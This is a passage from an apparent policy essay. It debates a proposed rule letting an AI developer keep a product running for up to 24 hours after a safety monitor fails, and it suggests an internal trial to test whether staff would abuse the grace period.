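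A flat ban on operating with a failed safeguard can also discourage staff from admitting faults. If the only lawful response to a brief fault is to withdraw a product that millions of people use, staff have a reason to decide that the fault does not count. They might call the monitor "degraded" or wait for another test. Allowing operation to continue for a short time makes it easier to admit the failure at once, and it triggers compensatory measures. The long-running fire watches at US reactors suggest that temporary measures can persist when a fault requires neither an immediate shutdown nor a repair by a set deadline.

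This reply assumes that people will report faults more honestly if they have a little time to fix them, and no AI developer has published data that would test this. A company could easily test it by running the clause internally for six months, recording every failure and its duration, and counting how often staff used most of the 24 hours. If repairs that had taken three hours began to take twenty, the critics would have been right about the limit, and the developer should shorten it.
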